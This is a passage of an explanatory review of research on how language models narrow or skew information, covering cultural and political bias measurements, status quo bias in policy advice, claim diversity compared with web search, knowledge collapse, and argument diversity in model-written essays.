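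The lean is not surprising, since most of the model's training text was in English and most of its raters were North American. It persisted even though Anthropic also trained the model on written principles that encouraged considering perspectives from outside the United States. More surprisingly, the amount of preference training had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This is hard to reconcile with the large shift in OpenAI's models, though Anthropic used different raters and a different method.

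Durmus and colleagues next added a perspective prompt, "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", for six countries. Overall, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the named country, but answers to individual questions could still be badly wrong. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when the prompt named Russia.

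When the prompt named Russia, the model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although more Russians call such relationships acceptable (42%) than unacceptable. Its written reply cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Durmus and colleagues warn that a shift towards a country's answers does not show a nuanced understanding of its people, and that the model's answers can contain harmful stereotypes. Their average across all questions would not reveal such a stereotype, because several improved answers can outweigh it.

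Translating the questions had less effect than naming the country. The model translated them into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the research team checked the translations. Its answers to the Russian questions were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians. When asked in Turkish whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, the model defended free speech. When asked in English, with Turkey named in the prompt, it said most Turks would want the government to be able to prevent such statements, which is the answer 57% of Turkish respondents chose. It gave deference to authority as one of its reasons, so a prompt can evidently produce both a country's majority answer and a stereotype of its people in the same reply.

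### Cultural prompting in 107 countries

A larger test covered 107 countries and territories. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models. People's answers to these questions place their country on a map of cultural values. One axis runs from concern with survival and security to self-expression, which includes tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular values. Distance on the map measures how much two sets of values differ.

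By default, the models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Tao and colleagues then used a persona prompt, which they call cultural prompting, to tell each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten versions of the wording.

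| Model | Average distance by default | With the country named | Countries where the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

People usually quote the last column, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement. GPT-3 moved closer to 80% of countries, a larger share than GPT-4o did, but its average distance barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell by about a third. GPT-4o's remaining average distance of 1.57 is roughly the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

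Naming Jordan produced one of the largest improvements, cutting GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. The worst results were mostly for places that the default answers had already matched. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48 and Luxembourg's from 0.59 to 2.72. These countries had little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain why the answers moved so far away. GPT-4o may have exaggerated whatever seemed distinctive about each country, as the Anthropic model did with Russia. Taiwan's result is harder to explain, since its distance started at 2.40 and rose to 3.94.

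This test also measures less than the polls do. It reduces each country's answers to an average, plotted as a single point, so a model could match Jordan's point perfectly without reflecting any of the disagreement among Jordanians.

Later reviews have not contradicted this result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that naming a country helps in most cases but does not fully remove the Western default. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes separate tests in which multilingual models' answers varied between cultures, but the values the models ranked highest for each culture correlated only weakly with survey answers from people there.

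### Does a survey answer predict anything else?

All of these results depend on multiple-choice answers, which small changes to the prompt can alter. Models may favour an option because of its position in the list, and rewording a question can change the answer, especially on controversial topics. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that users rarely make a chatbot choose from a fixed list of opinions, so forced choices are poor evidence of what users will read.

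Researchers can reduce the first problem by rewording each question several times. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open models in 14 languages, using 11 paraphrases of every statement in the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz. Larger models consistently leaned further towards the libertarian left, and positions varied considerably between languages and model families. Paraphrasing makes it less likely that such a lean is an accident of wording, but it doesn't show whether the models would express the same views outside a quiz.

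In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists, instead of giving the models a quiz. They used plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the description's writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They tested each model in whichever of six languages it supported.

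### Leaning towards the maker

The study, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, found differences by language and by the region where a model was made. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively negative about them. The differences were largest when models wrote in the language of their own region. American models writing in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

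Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was relatively favourable to people with progressive social values, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more like Grok, and Meta's were more like Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more supportive of the government's positions than Alibaba's. Buyl and colleagues suggest this may be because Baidu serves the domestic market and Alibaba competes abroad.

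The effect of language seems to conflict with what Durmus and colleagues found when they translated their questions, but both findings could hold, because Buyl and colleagues compared models only with other models, not with the public. A model's answers could move towards Russian opinion when someone writes in Russian and still be closer to American opinion overall.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. Buyl and colleagues inferred the developers' beliefs from each company's location and reputation rather than measuring them, and they say they did not try to identify causes. A Chinese model could favour Chinese leaders because its developers do, because the law requires it, or because they trained it on more Chinese text. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences between models may come from the grading. Two models could write much the same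 paragraph about Snowden and give it different grades for how flattering it is.

The divide between regions does not appear on every subject, either. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models differed mainly in whether they concentrated the money on a few areas or spread it out, and this did not depend on whether the company was Western or Chinese. All four tended to favour housing and youth unemployment over pensions and healthcare. The paper attributes this to how much people write about each problem, which would be dominance by frequency in text, but it inferred this from the answers and did not count anything in the training data. A government has far more reason to care how a chatbot describes its dissidents than how it would fund another country's pensions, so the maker's influence is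 plausibly strongest on subjects like dissidents.

### Policies that already exist

Chatbots also favour the status quo. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo tested this with pairs of policy questions, which ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes in detail. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The same chatbot advises against the pause when it is a new proposal, but advises keeping it when it is existing policy that the staffer is thinking of repealing.

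The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and described each policy once as new and once as existing. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to each of six chatbots, which produced 28,800 responses. Another AI model sorted the responses, and one researcher checked a sample by hand. The chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it was described as existing and about 34% of the time when it was described as new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

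ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66). The larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same scenario. The effect is large either way, and it was widespread, since differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

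The policy experiment shows something closer to what psychologists call status quo bias than to a preference for popular policies. The two versions of the turbine question differ only in the policy's place in the story. The policy itself is the same, so it is equally common in the training text and equally popular with the public in both. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a tendency to recommend "what is common or popular". William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated status quo bias in people in 1988. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their experiments with language models, which were more likely to choose a way of dividing a safety budget when the prompt called it the current one.

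Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repealing a rule has drawbacks and a rule's survival is some evidence, though weak, that people can tolerate it. It is less clear that this justifies doubling the rate of approval when the prompt gives no information about how well the policy has worked. The study found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes and home heating. The chatbots did suggest electric cars more often to people who already had one, but the researchers call that result tentative.

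Wynes recommends asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. This perspective prompt should at least bring out arguments that the default answer omits. A decision-maker could also ask the question twice, once with the policy in place and once without it, to see whether the advice changes.

### How developers test for political slant

AI companies also run their own tests, which work differently from polls. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 American political and cultural topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model then grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

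On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than its predecessors'. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher.

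Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposing sides, such as the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. A model scores well if it helps equally with both requests, and badly if, for example, it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

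The ranking deserves some caution, partly because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the responses. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the cases they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

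These companies also have reasons to want a good result. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its figures while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI". Anthropic also published its questions and grading instructions, which lets outsiders check the results.

Neither company compares its models with the public, which is the main difference from a poll. OpenAI compares answers with its own standard of objectivity, and Anthropic compares each answer with one written for the opposing side. A chatbot could get full marks from Anthropic by writing equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans, even if it never mentioned a view that neither party holds. OpinionQA has the opposite weakness, because it cannot give credit to a chatbot that sensibly explains both sides and declines to choose.

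Buyl and colleagues doubt that there is any neutral position to measure from, since what counts as neutral varies between cultures. They favour disclosure of design choices and competition between companies over government-enforced neutrality. Another way to assess slant is to ask users. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral and more trustworthy. User ratings measure how an answer comes across to readers, who may not notice what it has left out.

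Models may show a lean when giving advice that these tests miss. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) had six models pick a side on questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software and the authority of AI. It then asked each model either to write an argument for a given side or to advise a user who faced the decision and had said which way they were leaning. When giving advice, all six moved towards the side they had picked themselves. The size of the shift varied widely, and on public policy some models almost always went along with the user, some pressed their own position and some avoided taking sides. Most of Anthropic's pairs ask for an argument, an essay or an analysis from a stated side, so a model could do equally well on both halves of a pair and still steer undecided users.

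## Factual claims: 27 systems compared with a web search

A model can also narrow what people learn about ordinary facts. A thousand people could ask about the Falklands War and all get accurate answers, but learn the same dozen facts. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measured how many different claims models make about a topic and compared them with the pages that a Google search returns.

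### From answers to claims

The study covered 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Three came from OpenAI, and the other 24 belonged to the open model families Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Most of the 155 topics were people and events from 12 countries, such as Sejong the Great for Korea and the Dreyfus affair for France. Others were general, such as marriage and nuclear weapons.

The researchers started with 1,000 prompt templates, such as "write me an essay about" followed by a topic. They kept the 479 that asked for information rather than things like songs, and drew 200 of those at random. Every model answered every template on every topic twice, once from what it had learned in training and once with retrieval, which gave about 1.7 million answers (27 models × 155 topics × 200 templates × 2).

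Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, then split each answer into single claims, three sentences at a time, producing 70 million claims. In an automated check, the claims scored 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original text, and the splitting missed about one claim in every four passages.

Many of those claims repeat one another in different words, so Wright and colleagues grouped them by meaning, using entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their program compared each claim with the six most similar ones and grouped two claims only if each entailed the other. Software that compares the wording of sentences isn't good enough for this grouping, because it gives "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 to the same sentence with "not" in it.

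Under this strict rule, "The war began on 2 April 1982" and "The war began in April 1982" count as different claims, because the first entails the second but not the reverse. A model that varies how much detail it gives will therefore score higher than one that always gives the same amount. The grouping also made mistakes. In a check, about 14% of the ungrouped claims should have been in a group.

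### Counting claims fairly

Simply counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears in every answer. Wright and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology, Hill–Shannon diversity, which biologists use to count species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. The bracketed sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, and the exponential converts it into a number of claims.

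Suppose a model makes only four claims about a topic, with shares of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The four terms are 0.25, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.87. The score is *e*<sup>0.87</sup>, or about 2.4, so the model is as diverse as one that makes 2.4 claims equally often. If the shares were 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the score would be 3.2. It would reach 4 only if all four claims were equally common.

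Sample size causes another problem. A hundred claims may be nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer on a topic, but only a fraction of what a more varied model would produce. Comparing equal samples would then understate the difference between them. The researchers dealt with this by estimating the coverage of each sample, which is roughly the chance that the next claim drawn would be one they had already seen:

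*V* = 1 − (*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*) × (*n* − 1)*f*<sub>1</sub> / [(*n* − 1)*f*<sub>1</sub> + 2*f*<sub>2</sub>]

In this formula, *n* is the number of claims in the sample, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of groups that appear once and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number that appear twice. If 5 groups in a sample of 100 claims appear once and 5 appear twice, coverage is about 95%. If 40 appear once and 10 twice, it is about 60%. The researchers randomly discarded claims from the samples with higher coverage until all the models had equal coverage.

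The baseline used each topic as a Google query on 1 January 2026, with the region set to the United States, and took claims from the top 40 pages. The search samples had much lower coverage than the models' samples, so more sampling would have raised the search score further. The reported gap between search and the models is therefore a minimum.

### Newer, smaller and better-informed models

Each score in the table is the equivalent number of equally common claims per topic. The figures for a typical model are regression estimates.

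| Source of the claims | Average diversity |
|---|---|
| Typical model without retrieval | 940 |
| Typical model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google pages | 3,110 |

Every model scored below the search. The Google pages were 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which puts GPT-5 about 16% below them. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), an announcement of the study, turns this round and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied.)

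Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen. The largest increases between generations came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 was more than five times as diverse as GPT-4o. This is good evidence that models are not bound to become more uniform, although some of it depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues scored whole answers by their average similarity, as earlier research had done, most of the rise disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size. They argue that this measure is too coarse to detect differences between claims. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o is the most secure part of the finding because it appears on both measures.

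Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Medium-sized models had an estimated score of 910, while small models scored 219 higher and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues hypothesise that large models memorise more of their training text and so return to the same material whenever a prompt mentions the topic. This would fit with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models gained more from verbalized sampling, since a model that has memorised more may also leave more out of its usual answers. OpenAI does not disclose the size of its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5 is an exception.

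Retrieval raised a typical model's score by about 70%. The software took paragraphs from the top 20 Google results, picked those that best matched the prompt, and gave the model up to 1,000 tokens (several hundred words) of them. It also shuffled the more relevant paragraphs so that different prompts would draw on different material. Companies that run commercial chatbots have no particular reason to shuffle paragraphs this way, so chatbot users may benefit less from retrieval.

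### Which countries gain, and whose account they get

Without retrieval, most countries had similar scores, though those for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were somewhat higher. Retrieval raised scores far more for some countries than for others. The United States, India, Russia, France, China and the general topics gained the most, probably because the search returned more varied pages on those topics. Across the 12 countries and the general group, the diversity of the search results correlated at 0.73 with the gain from retrieval. A search from inside Ethiopia, or in Amharic, might have returned different pages.

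A model could also make many claims about a country that all come from foreigners' accounts of it. To test this, Wright and colleagues compared claims the models made without retrieval against English and local-language Wikipedia articles, for eight countries with active local Wikipedias. They calculated diversity using only the claims that matched an article. Claims that matched English articles were significantly more diverse than those that matched local-language articles for five countries, and the reverse was true for none. Topics from the United States were the best represented.

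The prompts were in English, so the result describes what an English speaker would read about Korea or Brazil. Koreans asking in Korean could get different claims. Some of the gap may also come from the method of comparison. A short local article contains fewer claims for a model to match, and a program may miss more matches when comparing text in two languages. The researchers left out Saudi Arabia because its local pages had so little content. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction from models trained mostly on English text.

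### More claims, but not necessarily more views or more truth

None of these scores measures the range of viewpoints in an answer. Adding the names of twenty ships and their commanders to an answer about the Falklands War would raise its score much more than adding Argentina's case for its continuing claim to the islands, although Argentina's case would tell the reader far more about the dispute.

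The study did not check whether the claims were true, so an invented date counts as a new claim, whether it comes from a model or a web page. Wright and colleagues acknowledge the need to consider diversity alongside accuracy and relevance.

Kirsten and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only valid answers. They asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist, and checked the names against lists from Wikipedia. In ten answers to the same prompt, each model named between 1.9 and 4 different valid people on average. The models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and they chose Einstein most often.

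Diversity instructions produced more valid names. With ten answers per prompt, asking for someone else in a follow-up message, or listing the names to avoid, added a median of 83 to 85 valid names across all the prompts. Asking for several people at once added 51. But 22% of the repeated requests produced no new valid name, usually because the model repeated one it had been told to avoid. Some models also began to name people who didn't qualify, which would look like a gain in diversity if claims were counted without checking them. Of the names from Qwen 2.5, 71% were invalid.

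The results are also old by the standards of the field, since the newest model in the study, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The remaining gap is small compared with the fivefold rise from GPT-4o, so another improvement even a fraction of that size would put a model above the search baseline. The finding that every system falls short of Google applies only to models released up to August 2025.

### Who reads forty pages?

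Wright and colleagues compare what 200 differently worded prompts would produce with what 40 web pages contain, counting the fortieth page as much as the first. Hardly anyone sends that many prompts or reads that many pages. According to a Pew analysis cited by Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) in *The Rise of AI Search*, people clicked on an ordinary Google result in 15% of visits when no AI summary appeared and in 8% when one did. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports from the same analysis that they clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits.

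Other studies have used comparisons closer to ordinary behaviour. Aral and colleagues put the same 12,000 queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries, and compared its AI Overviews (the summaries above some results) with the ordinary results. The AI text was less varied in every category of query. The difference remained after a model paraphrased a sample of both kinds of text in a uniform style, so AI's writing style doesn't fully explain it.

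Aral and colleagues also found that AI search linked more often to the thousand most-visited websites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found nearly the opposite across 11,500 queries: ordinary Google results were more likely to come from popular or institutional sites. The evidence that AI answers contain less variety is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour popular websites.

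Many of the questions people ask chatbots can't be usefully compared with a web search. *From Searchable to Non-Searchable* (Counts, 2026) examined more than 200,000 real exchanges with ChatGPT and judged that a search engine could not plausibly have answered almost 80% of the queries. These queries covered a broader range of topics than the searchable ones. For the searchable queries, ChatGPT's answers were less diverse than Google's results on most topics. Someone who moves from Google to a chatbot may therefore ask about more topics but get less diverse answers.

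An experiment at The Washington Post suggests the opposite. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in late 2024. All of them got a list of articles, and a randomly chosen group also got an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. The effective number of topics per reader, which measures how widely they read, rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the share of the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7%.

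The experiment added an AI answer to a search instead of replacing the search, which may be why the answer widened what people saw. Lee and colleagues also counted every answer displayed as information consumed, whether or not anyone read it. When they counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' choices were no more spread out than before. They also counted topics, which they inferred from the cited articles, so an answer could count as covering six topics even if it gave only the standard view of each.

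### Knowledge collapse

The long-run fear is a loop in which people read narrow answers and write narrower text, which later models learn from. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a gradual narrowing of both the information available to people and their sense of what is worth looking for. A document can survive in an archive but go unread because nobody thinks it is worth finding.

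Peterson simulated 25 people to see when this might happen. A bell-shaped curve represents the truth, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, a person can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. The AI samples leave out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and every ten rounds a new generation arrives and assumes that public knowledge is all there is to know.

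Peterson measured how far public knowledge ended up from the truth using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth than the first, although 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

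These numbers depend heavily on the simulation's settings. On a normal curve, a cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations discards about 45% of the distribution. When Peterson moved it to two standard deviations, which discards about 5%, cheap AI did very little damage. The loss was also smaller when people learned quickly that rare knowledge had become valuable, because they sought it out. Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails but did not keep shrinking. The simulation shows that cheaper information can leave a society knowing less, but it can't show that this is happening.

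The rise that Wright and colleagues measured is encouraging, because if newer models produce a wider range of claims, the cut-off is moving outwards, towards the settings where Peterson found little harm. But knowledge collapse is about what people know, which Wright and colleagues didn't measure. If models became more varied while people consulted fewer other sources, the range of what people know could still shrink. Counts found that the diversity of ChatGPT's answers predicted later changes in the diversity of users' questions. This may be a sign of an effect on people, but the correlation doesn't establish that the answers caused the change.

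Knowledge could also collapse if people put less effort into learning. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people add to general knowledge as they learn things for themselves. In the model, if AI agents do the work for them, people learn less and general knowledge declines. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the main result of such a model depends on how much people actually reduce their effort, which nobody measured, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge itself.

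### When models retrieve their own writing

Retrieval increased diversity more than anything else Wright and colleagues varied within a model, but they warn that the gain may last only as long as people write the pages it retrieves. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran an AI detector on the pages ChatGPT cited when answering about a thousand questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

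They then simulated what happens when a model's search results include its own writing. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. A model turned one of the answers into an article, the researchers replaced one of the original pages with it, and the process began again. When they asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the ten answers at first named different people. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Across 1,528 simulations of this and similar kinds, 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer each time. The answers did not converge in this way when the researchers added no AI-written articles.

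The streamers named most often at first did not always become dominant. One who had appeared in half the answers ended up in all of them, another who had appeared often disappeared, and repeated runs ended with different streamers. A view could therefore become dominant in text partly by luck, even if it was not especially common, popular or profitable beforehand.

The simulations make collapse easier than it would be on the real web, because nobody else publishes while the model is writing and the instructions for each article tell the model not to change the answer. Even in the most realistic version, which kept the original pages available and let a search tool choose among them, about three-quarters of the questions collapsed. A single article was often enough to start a collapse, because the models cited their own writing more often than expected from its share of the sources.

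### Would a mix of models help?

If each model repeats itself, using several different models might reduce the repetition. Hodel and West (2025) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group and trained each model on its own portion. The models then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them as training data for the next round. After each round, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

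A single model trained on all the text did best at first, but it deteriorated quickly once it was trained on its own output. The group of four had the best average over ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text to train on, but it improved in later rounds. When the models were nearly three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round helped, mainly for the single model, but having several models was still better.

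The largest of these models had 350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Hodel and West estimate that today's commercial models have trillions. They also scored the models on prediction and did not count claims or viewpoints. More importantly, they made their models differ by training each on separate text, whereas commercial developers draw on much the same web and filter it in similar ways. Kirsten and colleagues found that models from different developers favoured different names, so asking a second chatbot can turn up something new. But the pooled answers of all the models they tested still covered only 2% to 24% of the names on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession.

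## Public debates: model essays compared with human essays

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) counted arguments instead of factual claims. They gave models questions that editors had put to several human writers, then checked whether the models made as many different arguments as the writers had.

The human essays came from two American publications. Until 2018 *The New York Times* ran a feature called Room for Debate, in which several writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. *Boston Review* runs forums in which writers reply to a lead essay, typically in about 1,150 words. After leaving out questions whose answers change quickly with events, Kim and colleagues had 1,039 essays from 195 *Times* debates and 448 essays from 61 *Boston Review* forums.

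GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 then wrote 23,381 essays in total. The models could not search the web and were told to imagine writing on the date of the original debate. Each model first answered just the question, then wrote a varied set of essays, and finally wrote from the positions of particular human contributors.

### Matching the arguments

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, summarised each essay's main argument in one sentence and listed its supporting reasons. It then compared the main arguments from each debate two at a time and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs as matches. For example, "a well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people" and "a strict vegan diet doesn't suit everyone, because bodies differ" overlap only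 weakly, so they count as two arguments.

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated what share would be unique in samples of equal size:

*U*<sub>m</sub> = average over *i* of C(*n* − 1 − *d*<sub>i</sub>, *m* − 1) / C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, *d*<sub>i</sub> is how many of them match argument *i*, and *m* is the sample size. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches.

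Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument and the other seven each make their own. In a sample of five, the seven are always unique. If one of the two matching arguments is in the sample, the chance that the other is not is C(7, 4)/C(8, 4), or 35/70. The score is the average across all nine writers, (7 + 0.5 + 0.5)/9, or 89%. If five models all make the same argument, the score is zero.

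### One answer from each model

When the prompt contained only the question, Kim and colleagues sampled several essays from each of five models and picked out each model's most typical main argument. They compared these five arguments with samples of at most five arguments from the human writers. In the Times debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human share was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

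One Times debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table lists some of the arguments and how many of the nine writers and five models made each one.

| Main argument | Human writers | Models, question alone | Models, varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but stop chasing total sterility | 2 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, which saves lives | 1 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
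| The obsession began with 19th-century social factors, and advertising sustains it | 1 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Standards of hygiene differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred | 1 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| The obsession with sterility stops people connecting with one another | 0 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
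| Americans aren't too clean, but their habits slip dangerously in public places | 0 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

All five models gave the same moderate answer, a sensible one that two of the writers agreed with. Across the Times debates, 77% of the models' default arguments matched at least one human writer's, so the models were mostly giving views that people hold, but they gave the same views as each other.

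The 3.4% figure somewhat overstates how alike the models are, because it uses only each model's most typical argument and ignores the variety in its other essays. If all five models made the same argument in 60% of their essays and various others in the remaining 40%, their typical arguments would still be identical. The figure is a fair guide to what five people would probably read if each asked a different chatbot once, but a worse guide to everything the models write by default.

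On questions with two clear sides, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays. The models supported the proposition in 56.1% of their essays, and the human writers in 49.7%.

Some of the models had probably seen the older debates in training, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. If anything, remembering a debate should help a model reproduce the writers' different arguments. Kim and colleagues also checked six forums published between May 2025 and February 2026, at least some of which appeared after the training data of three of the models ended. In these forums, 84.0% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments.

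### Asking for a varied set

With the second prompt, a diversity instruction, the model had to write as many essays as there had been human writers, all in one reply. It was told to think of the range that a group of human writers would produce, and to vary the stance, central claim and supporting arguments as much as possible.

The instruction greatly widened the range of arguments. Within a model's own set of essays, the share of unique main arguments was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. Kim and colleagues calculated the human writers' share in the same way and got 62%. The instruction also balanced the two sides of yes-or-no questions, so that 49.6% of the models' essays were in support, almost exactly the human share.

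It improved fidelity less. Each model's set contained only 50% to 55% of the human writers' distinct arguments. Gemini's essays were far more varied than GPT's, but Gemini recovered at most five percentage points more of the human arguments. Much of Gemini's extra variety came from arguments that no human writer had made. In the Times debates, 40% to 52% of each model's main arguments matched no human writer's. In the *Boston Review* forums, 72% of the models' pooled arguments had no match.

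Using several models helped more. The five sets together contained 73.9% of the human arguments in the Times debates and 63.1% in the forums. But they recovered common arguments much better than rare ones. In the Times debates, the models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made.

Part of that difference comes from the method, since an argument made by three writers gives a model three versions to match. The content of the arguments also seems to matter. Kim and colleagues found that models reliably gave broad, direct answers but more often missed specific examples and narrow proposals. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four writers wanted to raise entrance fees and spend the money on overdue maintenance. None of the five models proposed this. They all proposed restricting access through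 reservations to put preservation first, which none of the writers had argued for.

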